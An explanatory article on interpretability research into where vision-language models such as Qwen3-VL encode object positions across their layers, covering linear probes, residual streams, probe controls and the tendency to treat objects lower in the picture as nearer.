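# Where Multimodal Language Models Encode Spatial Information Across Their Layers

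## How a vision-language model processes an image, and what counts as spatial information

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. It answers a question about an image one word or word-piece at a time, as a text-only model does. Many such questions are about space, such as which of two objects is nearer, what stands to the left of what, or whether a box would fit through a gap. Dozens of processing steps, called layers, lie between the pixels and the answer, and a growing body of research investigates which of them hold the positions of objects. Much of the disagreement in this research arises because "position" can mean any of several quantities, and a layer can "hold" a position in senses that need very different evidence.

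### From pixels to an answer

An example input is a 768-by-768-pixel picture of a red cube and a blue sphere on a grey floor, with the question "Is the red cube nearer than the blue sphere?" Researchers like such computer-rendered scenes because the program that draws them also records where each object is. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, on pictures of this size and kind. The team that built the models describes their parts (Qwen, 2025).

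The first part is the vision encoder, a network that cuts the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each one. A second, much smaller network, the projector, joins every 2 × 2 block of these vectors into one and converts the result to the format the language model takes as input. (The projector is called the "merger" in Qwen and an "adapter" or "connector" in other papers.) Each resulting vector is an image token, which represents a cell of 32 × 32 pixels, so the 768 × 768-pixel picture becomes a 24 × 24 grid of 576 image tokens. A nearby cube might cover thirty of them and a distant sphere only three or four.

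The question also becomes tokens, and the language model receives a single sequence with the image tokens before the text tokens. This sequence passes through a stack of decoder layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms each token separately. Each layer produces a new vector for every token, called its hidden state. Layer 0 refers to the input to the language model, before the first decoder layer.

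In these decoders, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, which limits where the model can compare the two objects' positions. The cube's image tokens have the same hidden states whatever the question asks, because the question comes after the image. The hidden states for the words "red cube" can depend on the image but not on the words "blue sphere", which come later. Researchers usually look at the last token of "red cube", called the name token. Nothing before "sphere" can depend on which second object the question names. The last token of the whole input is the answer token. The model uses its final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" gives the answer.

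Position information must therefore move between tokens as well as up through the layers. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran models on a picture and its mirror image, then transplanted some hidden states from one run into the other at a chosen layer. Transplanting the image tokens at early layers changed left/right answers, but doing so at later layers had little effect. The text tokens showed the reverse pattern, and transplanting the object names affected answers only in a narrow band of middle layers. The researchers propose that attention at the name token concentrates on the image tokens that show the object and adds a transformed copy of them, including location, to the name token's vector. They present their algebraic description of this mechanism as a simplified sketch and expect real circuits to be messier.

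A claim such as "layer 12 encodes position" is incomplete without a specified token. *SpatialProbe* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four places to look for spatial information: the object's image tokens at layer 0, the same tokens inside the language model, the name token and the answer token. Most of the earlier studies it lists examined only one or two of these.

Other VLMs depart from this design in ways that affect comparisons between layers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) uses two such models. LLaVA-1.5 passes on one token per patch, without merging. InternVL-3.5 cuts a large picture into tiles and adds a small version of the whole, so one object can have image tokens in two separate places. Gemma 4 12B Unified has no separate vision encoder and feeds lightly processed pixel patches to the decoder. *How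 Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) adapts this front end. *ReLoop-UME* (2026) reports that the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL has 28 decoder layers and the same-sized version of the newer Qwen3.5 has 24, and warns against assuming that the same fraction of the stack does the same job in both.

### Each layer adds to a running sum

A decoder layer does not replace a token's hidden state. It computes an update and adds it. If h₀ is the vector at layer 0 and dₖ is what layer k adds, then the hidden state after layer k is

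hₖ = h₀ + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a channel through which layers communicate. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it. If a researcher finds depth information in the hidden states after layer 16, it may therefore have already been there at layer 0.

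Information persists by default, but this isn't guaranteed. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components erase old information by writing its negative. Schaumlöffel and colleagues trained classifiers to recover each image token's row and column in LLaVA and InternVL. This was easy in the early layers of the vision encoders and nearly impossible by the last ones. It became possible again some way into the language model. Readability can therefore fall and then rise with depth, and the rise looks like the result of new computation in the layers where it happens.

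Qwen3-VL uses a technique called DeepStack, which takes vectors from three intermediate layers of the vision encoder and adds them to the image tokens at the first three decoder layers. The running sum for these tokens therefore includes terms that no decoder layer computed. (*ReLoop-UME* lists decoder indices 5, 11 and 17 for these additions in the 2B model, but those are more likely the encoder layers that supply the vectors, since Qwen's report puts the additions at the first three decoder layers.) In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) gave the ordinary input and the DeepStack additions conflicting versions of a photograph, with one object recoloured. In the 8B and 32B models, recolouring the object in the ordinary input changed 65–74% of the answers about its colour, while recolouring it in the DeepStack additions changed none. This suggests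 the additions have little effect when the ordinary input is clear, but the test concerned colour and doesn't show how much they contribute to the readability of depth.

A model can also get position in the image from how its tokens are numbered. The Qwen models number every image token by row and column, as *Qwen-3D* (2026) explains for Qwen2.5-VL, and use these numbers to compute attention in each layer. Row and column can therefore very likely be recovered from their image tokens.

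The simple sum also does not describe some recent language models. *GHC* (2026) describes hyper-connections, which keep several parallel streams and mix them. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes models in which each layer receives a learned weighted combination of earlier outputs. In such models, researchers must define "the hidden state after layer 16" more precisely before they can measure it.

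### What papers mean by "spatial"

Suppose the camera is level, 1.5 metres above the floor, with a focal length of 600 pixels. The cube is 3 metres ahead and half a metre to the left, and the sphere is 6 metres ahead and one metre to the right.

Picture position is where an object appears in the image. The cube meets the floor 100 pixels left of the centre and 300 below it, and the sphere meets the floor 100 pixels right of the centre and 150 below it. Depth is the distance from the camera along the viewing direction, which is 3 metres for the cube and 6 for the sphere. World coordinates locate each object in a frame fixed to the scene, such as one with its origin at a corner of the room. If the camera moves 9 metres forward and turns around, the cube's depth becomes 6 metres and the sphere's becomes 3. The correct answer to the question then changes from yes to no, but the world coordinates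 don't change. A layer that encoded only world coordinates, however accurate, and nothing about the camera would therefore lack the information needed to answer the question.

A pairwise relation between two objects can be yes-or-no, such as "nearer" or "left of", or a quantity, such as the 3.35-metre distance along the floor between the cube and the sphere. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) covers only the depth order of two objects, while *Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) treats left/right, above/below and near/far as three separate axes.

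Neighbourhood structure is coarser because it records only which objects are close to each other. Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, call it scene topology and compare it to the cognitive maps that psychologists attribute to animals. A layout and its mirror image have the same neighbourhoods, and so do the two camera views above. Evidence that a layer preserves neighbourhoods therefore doesn't show that it distinguishes left from right or near from far.

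Papers that all report "spatial representations" have measured rather different things:

| Study | Quantity | Where the study looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | Row and column of each image token | Each image token |
| Kang and colleagues | Cell of a 4 × 4 picture grid that contains the object | Name token |
| Min and colleagues | Left/right, above/below and near/far | Answer token |
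| Zou and Marttinen | Which of two objects is nearer | Difference between the two objects' image tokens; answer token |
| Dan | Depth and sideways position on the ground | Object's image tokens; depth also at the name token |
| Wang and Gao | Scene coordinates, pairwise distances, neighbourhoods | Object's image tokens, averaged over video frames |

### Why picture and scene are hard to tell apart

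These quantities are distinct on paper, but in most pictures they move together, and the geometry of a camera explains why. In the simplest camera model, a point that lies Y metres below the lens and Z metres ahead appears fY/Z pixels below the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Every point on flat ground lies the same distance below the lens, namely the camera's height H. So a ground point at depth Z appears

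v = fH/Z

pixels below the centre. As Z grows, v shrinks towards zero, which puts the horizon of a level camera at the centre line. Min and colleagues give this derivation in full. With f = 600 and H = 1.5, depths of 3, 6 and 12 metres give 300, 150 and 75 pixels.

Solving the formula for depth gives Z = fH/v, or 900/v here. For a fixed camera and objects on the floor, height in the picture and depth therefore determine each other. A layer that encoded only picture height would be enough to tell, without error, which of any two objects was nearer. It would also allow good estimates of depth in metres. If objects stood at depths spread evenly between 3 and 12 metres, the best straight-line fit from v to Z would explain 88% of the variance in depth (R² = 0.88), although the true relation is a curve.

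Dan fitted a linear regression to the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-4B and recovered depth with an R² of 0.86 at layer 0 and 0.93 at layer 16. Without the model, the same regression on exact pixel measurements of the objects reached 0.87, and a more flexible method on the same measurements reached 0.95. Dan concludes that the picture's information reaches the language model, not that the model builds a better layout than the picture supplies. That seems right, because the rise from 0.86 to 0.93 could simply mean that the layers put the same information into a form that is more linearly related to depth.

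The same problem affects neighbourhoods, but less severely. Objects close together on the floor are mostly close together in the picture, but far from the camera, objects that look close together are often far apart on the floor. In the example, 75 pixels of picture height separate floor points at depths of 3 and 4 metres, and 75 pixels also separate points at 6 and 12 metres.

An object's vertical position in the image is not a reliable guide to its distance when the object is above the ground. A point at height h appears f(H − h)/Z pixels below the horizon, so a cube on a 75-centimetre table 6 metres away appears 75 pixels below it, the same as a spot on the floor 12 metres away. A ball on the floor at 8 metres would appear lower in the image than the cube, even though it is farther away. Tilting the camera up or down changes the formula but not the ordering of ground points.

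The shortcut of treating the lower object as the nearer one often works in photographs. Zou and Marttinen took pairs of objects from indoor photographs with measured depth and kept those with a clear difference in picture height. The lower object was nearer in 76.3% of these pairs. Min and colleagues examined the depth questions in two benchmarks and found that the farther object was higher in the picture in 80.9% of those in EmbSpatial-Bench and 60.5% of those in CV-Bench-3D. It was lower in only about 11% of the questions in each, and the rest had no clear difference in height. In Dan's rendered scenes, the lower object was nearer in all 480 questions about which object is closer, and editing hidden states along a "depth" direction could not separate depth from picture row. Rendered scenes can also be designed to avoid the shortcut. Min and colleagues did this by placing objects on the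 walls and ceiling of a tunnel, where height in the picture no longer reveals depth.

### Four claims about a layer

The weakest claim about spatial information in a layer is that position can be decoded from the layer's hidden states. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe, a simple regression or classifier trained on hidden states and tested on new scenes. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state it receives, so a quantity that can be decoded after one layer can often be decoded after many later layers.

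Saying that the layer *computes* position is a stronger claim, and testing it requires a comparison with the layer's own input. No layer can add information about the picture that the pixels lacked, but it can turn that information into a form that a simple probe can read. In Zou and Marttinen's results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe for which object is nearer scored 74.0% before the projector and 99.7% at layer 0, which left the decoder layers almost no room to improve accuracy. In Gemma-4-12B the figures were 62.5% and 66.0%, and accuracy approached its ceiling only after the first decoder layer. That is roughly what one would expect if this is the version of Gemma without a vision encoder, since the decoder would have to do more of the visual processing. Zou and Marttinen caution that such probes find where depth becomes linearly accessible, not where it first exists.

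Neither claim is about the model's answer. In rendered scenes where height in the picture was a misleading cue to depth, the depth order read from Qwen3-VL-8B's image tokens was correct in 99.0% of cases, while the model's answers were correct in 42.8%. To show that the answer depends on position at a given layer, researchers have to change the hidden states there and see whether the answer changes. Yang and colleagues test whether position is sufficient by pushing the hidden state towards another position and checking for the matching answer. They test whether it is necessary by erasing the position and checking whether accuracy falls. Both tests use random edits of equal size as the baseline. The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In Dan's experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B, swapping two objects' depths in the image tokens shifted answers at layers 8 and 12 but no longer did so by layer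 20, even though a probe could still read depth from those tokens at layer 28.

A model's answer can depend on the hidden state at a layer even if that layer did not compute the spatial information in it. For example, overwriting the hidden state at layer 8 destroys whatever the encoder and the first seven layers put there, so the answer may change even if layer 8 contributed nothing.

The strongest claim is that the layer is a functional module for position, meaning that it computes position and that removing it impairs spatial answers much more than other answers. Supporting this claim requires evidence that the layer computes position and that the model depends on it, as well as comparisons with other abilities and other layers. If removing a layer ruins answers about both depth and colour, this shows that the model needs the layer, but not that the layer is a spatial module.

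## Linear probes that read object positions from each layer

Researchers usually fit a separate linear probe at each layer and plot the scores. Most claims about where a VLM encodes position start from such a plot.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

Dan's probes of Qwen3-VL follow the usual procedure. The program that renders a scene also records each object's mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object. Dan averages the hidden states of the image tokens that the mask covers, weighting each token by the share of its cell inside the mask. If a cube fills three cells and 40% of a fourth, their tokens get weights of 1, 1, 1 and 0.4. Dividing the weighted sum of their hidden states by 3.4 gives the cube's vector x, which contains a few thousand numbers.

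The probe predicts a coordinate y, such as depth, as w·x + b. Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

over the training objects. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, because a regression with thousands of free weights could otherwise fit accidents of the training data. If the vectors and coordinates both have mean zero, the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where each row of X is one object's vector. Cross-validation inside the training data sets λ.

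Dan divides the scenes into five groups, fits the probe on four, and predicts the object positions in the fifth. He rotates the groups until every object has a prediction from a probe that wasn't trained on its scene, and repeats this at every fourth layer from 0 to 36.

The score is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ the mean of the true values. Suppose three objects have depths of 2, 4 and 6. The mean is 4, and the squared distances from it add up to 8. Predictions of 3, 4 and 5 have squared errors that add up to 2, so R² = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Predictions of 6, 4 and 2 have squared errors of 16, 0 and 16, so R² = 1 − 32/8 = −3. Guessing 4 for every object would give 0.

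The first set of predictions has the objects in the correct order but halves the distances between them, which lowers the score by a quarter. The second set reverses the order. Both have a squared correlation of 1 with the true positions, so reporting squared correlation as R² would hide both errors.

Dan also subtracts the scene's average from the coordinates and from the hidden states, so the score measures only objects' positions relative to one another. A probe that had learned only how far the camera is from the whole group would score zero.

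### CueClash and its probes

The probes are part of a larger study of why VLMs misjudge layouts. In one image from the CueClash benchmark, a cube appears 132 pixels wide and the gap it might pass through appears 60 pixels wide. The cube looks too wide only because it is nearer to the camera. Measured on the floor, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube fits. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, answered that it doesn't fit.

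CueClash contains true-or-false statements about five relations: closer, taller, touching, between and fits. For each relation, Dan chooses a cue that someone might read directly from the picture, such as pixel width for "fits", and balances the statements so that the cue is right exactly half the time. The shortcut gap is a model's accuracy when the cue is right minus its accuracy when the cue is wrong. For the three commercial models, it ranged from 18 to 37 percentage points. Two relations have misleading-cue items that are also harder for other reasons, and without those relations the range is 7 to 29 points. The models got 99–100% right when Dan replaced the picture with ground coordinates and exact definitions of the relations, so their difficulty is in working out the layout from the picture.

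Dan couldn't look inside those models, so the probes use Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B instead. They cover 7,002 objects in 1,252 scenes. For comparison, Dan also ran the same ridge regression, and a more flexible method, gradient-boosted trees, on exact pixel measurements of each object, such as its box, centre and visible area, without using either model. For the last column below, Dan used the predicted positions to work out whether each of 600 statements was true.

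| Input to the regression | Depth R² | Sideways R² | Statements right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B hidden states, layer 16 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 80.2% |
| Pixel measurements, ridge | 0.87 | 0.96 | 87.8% |
| Visible boxes only, ridge | 0.86 | 0.96 | 79.5% |
| Pixel measurements, boosted trees | 0.95 | 0.98 | – |

A ridge regression on pixel measurements comes within 0.06 of the probe's 0.93 without using the language model. The gap isn't due to chance (Dan's interval for it is 0.05 to 0.07). The hidden states also predict 48% of the variance in depth that the pixel regression leaves unexplained, so they seem to contain information that the pixel measurements lack.

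The boosted-tree results undermine that interpretation. The trees use the same measurements, plus each measurement's mean and spread across the scene, and reach 0.95. The measurements therefore contained at least as much information about depth as the probe recovered from the hidden states, and the ridge regression missed some of it. The probe's 0.86 at layer 0 fits this explanation, since most of what the probe can read is present before any decoder layer has run.

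These results don't prove that the model lacks a three-dimensional layout. In these scenes, an object's depth and its row in the picture have a correlation of −0.94, so a model with a real layout would score nearly the same as one with a good copy of the picture. The best hint that the model has more than a copy comes from probes that Dan trained on the easy and medium scenes and tested on the hard ones, which differ in clutter, camera elevation, shadows and occlusion. Probes on the 4B model's hidden states scored 0.79, while those on the pixel measurements scored 0.66. But the 0.66 comes from ridge regression, and the boosted trees had already shown that ridge understates what the measurements contain.

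A higher R² for depth also doesn't make a layout more useful. Positions read from the hidden states have a better depth score than those from the ridge regression on pixels, but they settle fewer of the statements (80.2% versus 87.8%). Sideways errors probably matter more for relations like "touching" and "fits", where a small displacement changes the answer.

The 8B model has a different curve, with a depth score that rises from only 0.61 at layer 0 to 0.89 at layer 28. The decoder layers may well contribute more in this model, but some of the rise could come from the DeepStack additions, which all arrive before Dan's next reading at layer 4. The measure also matters, because putting two objects in order is easier than placing several at the right distances. A layer could therefore seem to encode depth fully on a test of order but only partly on this one.

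Dan also asked the models to write down each object's ground position. In the 4B model's maps, the ratio of depth to width is a quarter of its true value, while the probe's layout has almost exactly the right proportions. This difference is weaker evidence than it appears, because any regression trained on true positions learns the right proportions, and the model had no such training. The 4B model is also weak at the task in general. It got 61.8% of the statements right from the picture and only 53.0% from ground coordinates.

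### SpatialProbe: position, orientation and shape in 18 models

Yang and colleagues ask the same question of more models and more properties. SpatialProbe tests 18 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on simulated tabletops with 256 everyday objects and 15 camera viewpoints. Its construction test uses 1,062 questions to check whether position, orientation and geometry can be read from the hidden states. Position means left/right, near/far and above/below. Orientation means which way an object, or a part of it such as a handle, is facing. Geometry means whether two blocks built from small cubes fit together without rotation.

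Each probe is a classifier. For a relation between two objects, it receives the difference between their vectors. For geometry, it receives both vectors side by side, and at the answer token it receives only that token's hidden state. Each model has a separate probe for each question type at each of four places. The researchers pick the layer for each place by accuracy on the training questions, averaged over question types, and then score the probe on separate test questions. If they picked the best of twelve layers using the test questions, its accuracy would be partly due to luck.

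Since the questions have different numbers of options, the study rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100. With K options and accuracy a, the rescaled score is 100 × (a − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), so 70% on a four-option question becomes 60. The averages over the 18 models are:

| Property | Image tokens, layer 0 | Image tokens, inside the decoder | Name token | Answer token | The models' answers |
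|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 87.7 | 93.9 | 86.1 | 84.5 | 51 |
| Orientation | 48.6 | 58.1 | 52.4 | 54.0 | 15 |
| Geometry | 19.4 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0 |

Object positions can be read from every layer, yet the models' answers score only 60% of what a probe scores on the answer token. The answers match the probe on left/right but fall behind on the other two relations. On above/below, they fall behind because they tend to follow height in the picture. The models answer 90.0% of questions correctly when the cube that is higher in the picture is also above the other, but only 34.8% when it isn't, while the probes stay between 81% and 96%. The probes are therefore picking up more than picture height, though this is harder to establish for depth in CueClash.

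The averages for orientation combine very different results for whole objects (67–82) and their parts (30–39). The probes also distinguish facing towards or away from the camera much more easily than facing left or right. They barely read geometry, and what they do detect seems to be mostly rotation. The probe on the image tokens inside the decoder correctly identifies blocks that don't fit in 70.8% of cases when the blocks are rotated differently, but in only 45.3% when their shapes don't match. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so Yang and colleagues repeated the test with small neural networks as probes, and these read geometry no better.

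Part of the gap between 84.5 and 51 arises because each probe was trained on labelled examples of one type of question, while the models answered without any such training. Some of the gap may also reflect information that the models encode but don't use in their answers.

### Comparing a question with its reverse

Min and colleagues use a method that needs no training. They ask a model "Is A to the left or right of B?" and "Is B to the left or right of A?" about the same picture, then subtract one answer token's hidden state from the other's. This cancels what the two runs share, and the remaining vector δ should reflect the relation. Repeating this over many pictures gives a set of vectors for each of left/right, above/below and far/close.

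They compute two numbers. Axis coherence is the average cosine between these vectors, after reversing the sign of those from the opposite relation so that, for instance, all of them point towards "far". A coherence of 1 means that the model shifts its hidden state in the same direction every time, and unrelated directions give about 0. The entanglement index checks whether "above" and "far" share a direction. If μ is the average vector for each relation, the index is

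¼ [cos(μ_above, μ_far) + cos(μ_below, μ_close) − cos(μ_above, μ_close) − cos(μ_below, μ_far)].

The index is 0.5 if the first two cosines are 0.5 and the last two are −0.5, and it is 0 if height and distance have independent directions.

Distance had the lowest coherence in every model. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B it was 0.043, against 0.367 for left/right and 0.293 for above/below. The index was positive throughout, so "higher" and "farther" overlap in the hidden states. More training on spatial questions didn't reliably fix this. With two million extra examples, Molmo-7B's coherence rose from 0.228 to 0.574 for above/below but only from 0.075 to 0.112 for distance, and its index rose from 0.279 to 0.474. RoboRefer-2B, a robotics model with more than 20 million training examples, had a distance coherence of 0.182 and an index of 0.362, compared with 0.104 and 0.550 for a model with the same base and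 two million examples.

The models' answers show the same confusion between height in the picture and distance. In photographs, the Qwen2.5-VL-3B version trained on two million extra examples answered 60.9% of depth questions correctly when the farther object was higher in the picture, and 24.0% when it was lower. Models with higher distance coherence in the rendered tunnel scenes also tended to be more accurate on the misleading questions in two sets of photographs (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.80).

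That correlation is good evidence that coherence measures something that carries over between kinds of picture, but it is weaker evidence about spatial representation. Reversing the question also reverses the correct answer, and the researchers take the hidden states at the token that produces the answer, between 71% and 93% of the way through the model's layers. The vector δ may therefore consist largely of the difference between states that produce "far" and states that produce "close". A model that often gets distance wrong would then have vectors pointing in inconsistent directions, and so low coherence, whatever its earlier layers contained.

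The choice of layer also limits the method. Min and colleagues choose one layer for each model family, mainly by looking for where coherence levels off near its peak. They then redrew the layers at random 1,000 times from the range where coherence was already high, and the ranking of models by distance coherence hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.93 with the original). Because the check covered only that range, it supports the comparison between models but can't show in which layers the spatial directions arise.

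### Controls and what they exclude

**Splitting by scene or object.** Objects in one picture share a camera, and attention spreads information about the whole picture among its tokens. If some of a scene's objects were in the training set and others in the test set, the probe could do better by recognising the scene. Dan prevents this by keeping all of a scene's objects in the same set. Yang and colleagues also keep the test objects out of the training set, so their probes can't succeed by learning that certain mugs usually stand on the left. Neither kind of split removes picture cues such as "lower means nearer", which hold equally well in new scenes.

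A probe with enough freedom can learn a task by itself, using the hidden states only to identify the item it has been given. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for parts of speech. They gave each word a fixed random label, so that a probe could score well only by memorising each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5.

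The same experiments show that comparing layers by accuracy alone can be misleading. In ELMo, an older language model, the first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may have scored higher only because words are easier to identify there. A spatial version of the control could assign each kind of object, such as red cubes, a random position that stays fixed across scenes. If the probe learned those positions easily from a layer, object identity would be easy to read there, and the layer's score for true positions would deserve more suspicion.

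*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because the best way to solve one is pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on a control task and so appeared to be the least selective method tested, although the study's other results suggested the opposite. The paper considers whether a model's hidden states can help with the random task, in which case a high control score is not entirely due to the probe. This explanation seems right for images too, since an image token surely contains the object's colour.

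A more recent design might suit depth better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states along a model's written reasoning, where the position in the chain already predicts the label. One of its controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so position can't explain any advantage the real probe has over this control. For VLMs, a researcher could shuffle depths only among objects at about the same height in the picture. In CueClash, this would leave little depth variation to predict within each group, which is a reason to use other scenes.

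Dan's pixel measurements provide a control based on regressions on the input alone, and this control matters even more at the answer token. Among statements with a misleading cue, excluding those that used the relation "closer", a probe at the 4B model's answer token recovered the truth in 65.8% of cases, while the model's own answers were right in 51.0%. In a version of the test that included "closer", the probe scored 71.2%. Shuffling the training labels reduced that score to about 50%, so the fitting procedure wasn't leaking the answers. By the usual standards, these results are evidence that the model encodes correct information that its answers don't reflect.

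Then Dan fitted boosted trees to the pixel measurements of the objects in each statement, together with the relation and some facts about the wording. The trees had no access to the model, yet they were right in 65.2% of cases. The probe's advantage over the model's answers also grew from 3 points with 240 training statements to 15 points with 960. The probe seems to have learned the relations from its labels, using object measurements that the answer token happens to carry. Random labels couldn't have revealed this, because the information really is in the hidden state. Its presence there is doubtful evidence that the model had worked out the answer.

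The model also receives the question's wording, and removing the picture tests how much that wording contributes. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, probed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer token and could read above/below with 94.1% accuracy, left/right with 84.9% and front/back with 77.2%. When they replaced the photographs with grey rectangles, accuracy on left/right questions fell from 82% to 49%, but accuracy on above/below questions barely changed (59% with the photographs, 60% without). They conclude that the probe was reading a tendency to answer "above".

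The experiment shows that the answers about above/below don't depend on the picture, but the conclusion about the probe doesn't quite follow. A fixed habit would be the same for every question, so it couldn't help a probe tell the "above" cases from the "below" cases. The probe must have used something that varies, which could be the picture or the names of the objects, since lamps are usually above rugs. Fitting the probe to hidden states from the grey-rectangle runs would distinguish these possibilities. Zou and Marttinen control for both the image and the object categories in their depth probes, and conclude that the signal depends on the image and reflects more than apparent size and picture height.

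**Untrained networks.** Fitting the same probe to a network with random weights shows how much of the score comes from the network's design. If the whole VLM is random, image tokens may still encode their row and column, because the Qwen models number them that way, and on a flat floor the row nearly determines the depth. Randomizing only the decoder and keeping the trained vision encoder is a more useful test for questions about layers. Each decoder layer adds its output to a running sum, so a good part of the 0.86 at layer 0 might survive many untrained layers. Only a score above this random-decoder baseline would be evidence of something the decoder learned to do.

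### The probe often knows where to look

None of these controls addresses the help that a probe gets from the masks. Dan points out that the probes receive a segmentation of the picture and the model doesn't. When someone asks about the red cube, the model has to find the right tokens among 576 using only the words "red cube", but the researcher has already selected those tokens for the probe. A high score on masked image tokens therefore shows that position can be read once the object has been found, not that the model can find it. Yang and colleagues' image-token probes have the same advantage.

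A probe without a mask can score well for a different reason, without identifying the right object. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, probed Qwen3-VL-8B on diagrams of lettered shapes joined by arrows, using one probe per layer for all image tokens. In early runs, a probe for the colour of shape A was almost perfect at some tokens because it output whatever colour was there, whether or not the shape was A. Adding diagrams with no shape A, for which the correct output was "absent", solved the problem. The researchers also tested the probes on layouts that weren't in the training set.

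Their results again show a gap between probes and answers. Probes could read an arrow's direction from the model's hidden states, but the model answered correctly only 53.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Some of their image-token scores should be discounted, however, because each layer's score is that of its best token, and any score above chance counts as success. Each layout has 200 test diagrams for a two-way question, so the accuracy of a probe that only guesses has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. If errors were independent across tokens, the best of several hundred could reach nearly 60% by luck.

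Probing name tokens avoids the problem of masks, because the model itself must have moved the object's position information there. At layer 0, Dan's depth probe on the 4B model's name tokens scores 0.00, as expected, since no image information has reached the words yet. At layer 20 it scores 0.88, close to the 0.92 from masked image tokens. The model therefore connects names with positions, at least when every object has its own colour. It is less clear whether the model uses the position information at the name tokens to answer, because Dan's edits to those tokens didn't move the answers in the intended direction.

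## Separating where an object is from what it is

An object's hidden state encodes its colour and shape as well as its position, so comparing whole hidden states can fail to reveal position. Suppose changing an object's colour changes its hidden state ten times as much as moving the object across the room does. The hidden states most similar to a red cube's will then belong to other red objects, wherever they are. A linear probe is less vulnerable to this problem because it can give the colour directions zero weight, but it has to learn those weights from a limited number of examples.

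Wang and Gao argue that information about colour and shape does hide an object's position in VLMs, and they propose a way to remove that information. The method is simple and fairly sound, but the measurements that motivate it have several problems.

### Colour, shape and position in the raw hidden states

Their dataset, SynSpat3D, has 1,000 computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders on a flat floor of 8 by 8 units. Each scene has 3 to 8 objects according to the appendix, but 6 to 12 according to the main text. Each object has one of eight colours and one of three sizes. The generator chooses colour and shape independently of position, so knowing that an object is a red cube does not help predict where it is.

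The model receives 16 frames of each scene from a moving camera. By default, the camera swings around the objects while its height, distance and aim drift. Wang and Gao average each object's image tokens within its mask, much as Dan does, and then average over the frames to get one vector per object per scene.

For colour and shape, they use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the five training objects with the most similar vectors and takes the most common label. For coordinates, they use ridge regression. At layer 17 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 decoder layers, the results are:

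| Property | Score | Score with no information |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | accuracy 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Colour | accuracy 0.51 | 0.125 |
| z-coordinate | R² 0.28 | 0 |
| x-coordinate | R² −0.09 | 0 |

In these scenes, the z-coordinate is height above the floor, and the generator sets it to the object's radius so that everything rests on the ground. Because z depends only on size, the probe's score of 0.28 on it may just mean that the probe can partly tell large objects from small ones, rather than read their position. Wang and Gao attribute the score to depth cues in the pictures. The results include no score for y, the other floor coordinate, so x is the only direct test of where an object stands, and the probe predicts x less accurately than guessing the average would.

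Wang and Gao also measured how much of the hidden states' energy (the sum of their squared values) lies along the directions for each property. Seven colour directions hold 11.86% of it, one shape direction holds 0.88%, and three position directions hold 0.085%. The colour directions therefore hold about 140 times as much energy as the position directions, compared with about 23 times as much in InternVL3-8B.

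The position figure is less informative than it looks. The hidden states have about 4,000 dimensions, so three random directions would hold 3/4,000 of the energy on average, or 0.075%, and the three position directions hold barely more. These directions come from a ridge regression on the objects' coordinates, and they may be mostly noise if that regression can't predict x in new scenes.

The comparison also favours colour. Wang and Gao compute the colour directions from differences between the average states for each colour, which show how far the states move when colour changes. A regression's weights don't measure this, because they also cancel out whatever else varies. The ratio of 140 is therefore poor evidence of how weakly the model encodes position.

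### Why these scores are so far below Dan's

Dan's depth probe on Qwen3-VL-4B scored 0.93. The two studies used different models, and their tasks differ even more. Neither tested which differences matter, so the explanations here are inferences.

Dan's probes predict positions relative to the camera, from a single still picture in which an object's row nearly determines its depth. Wang and Gao's probe predicts x in a frame fixed to the scene, but the background is plain grey and nothing in it indicates which way the x-axis points. If the camera starts from a different side in each scene, even a perfect layout relative to the camera wouldn't be enough to determine the direction of x.

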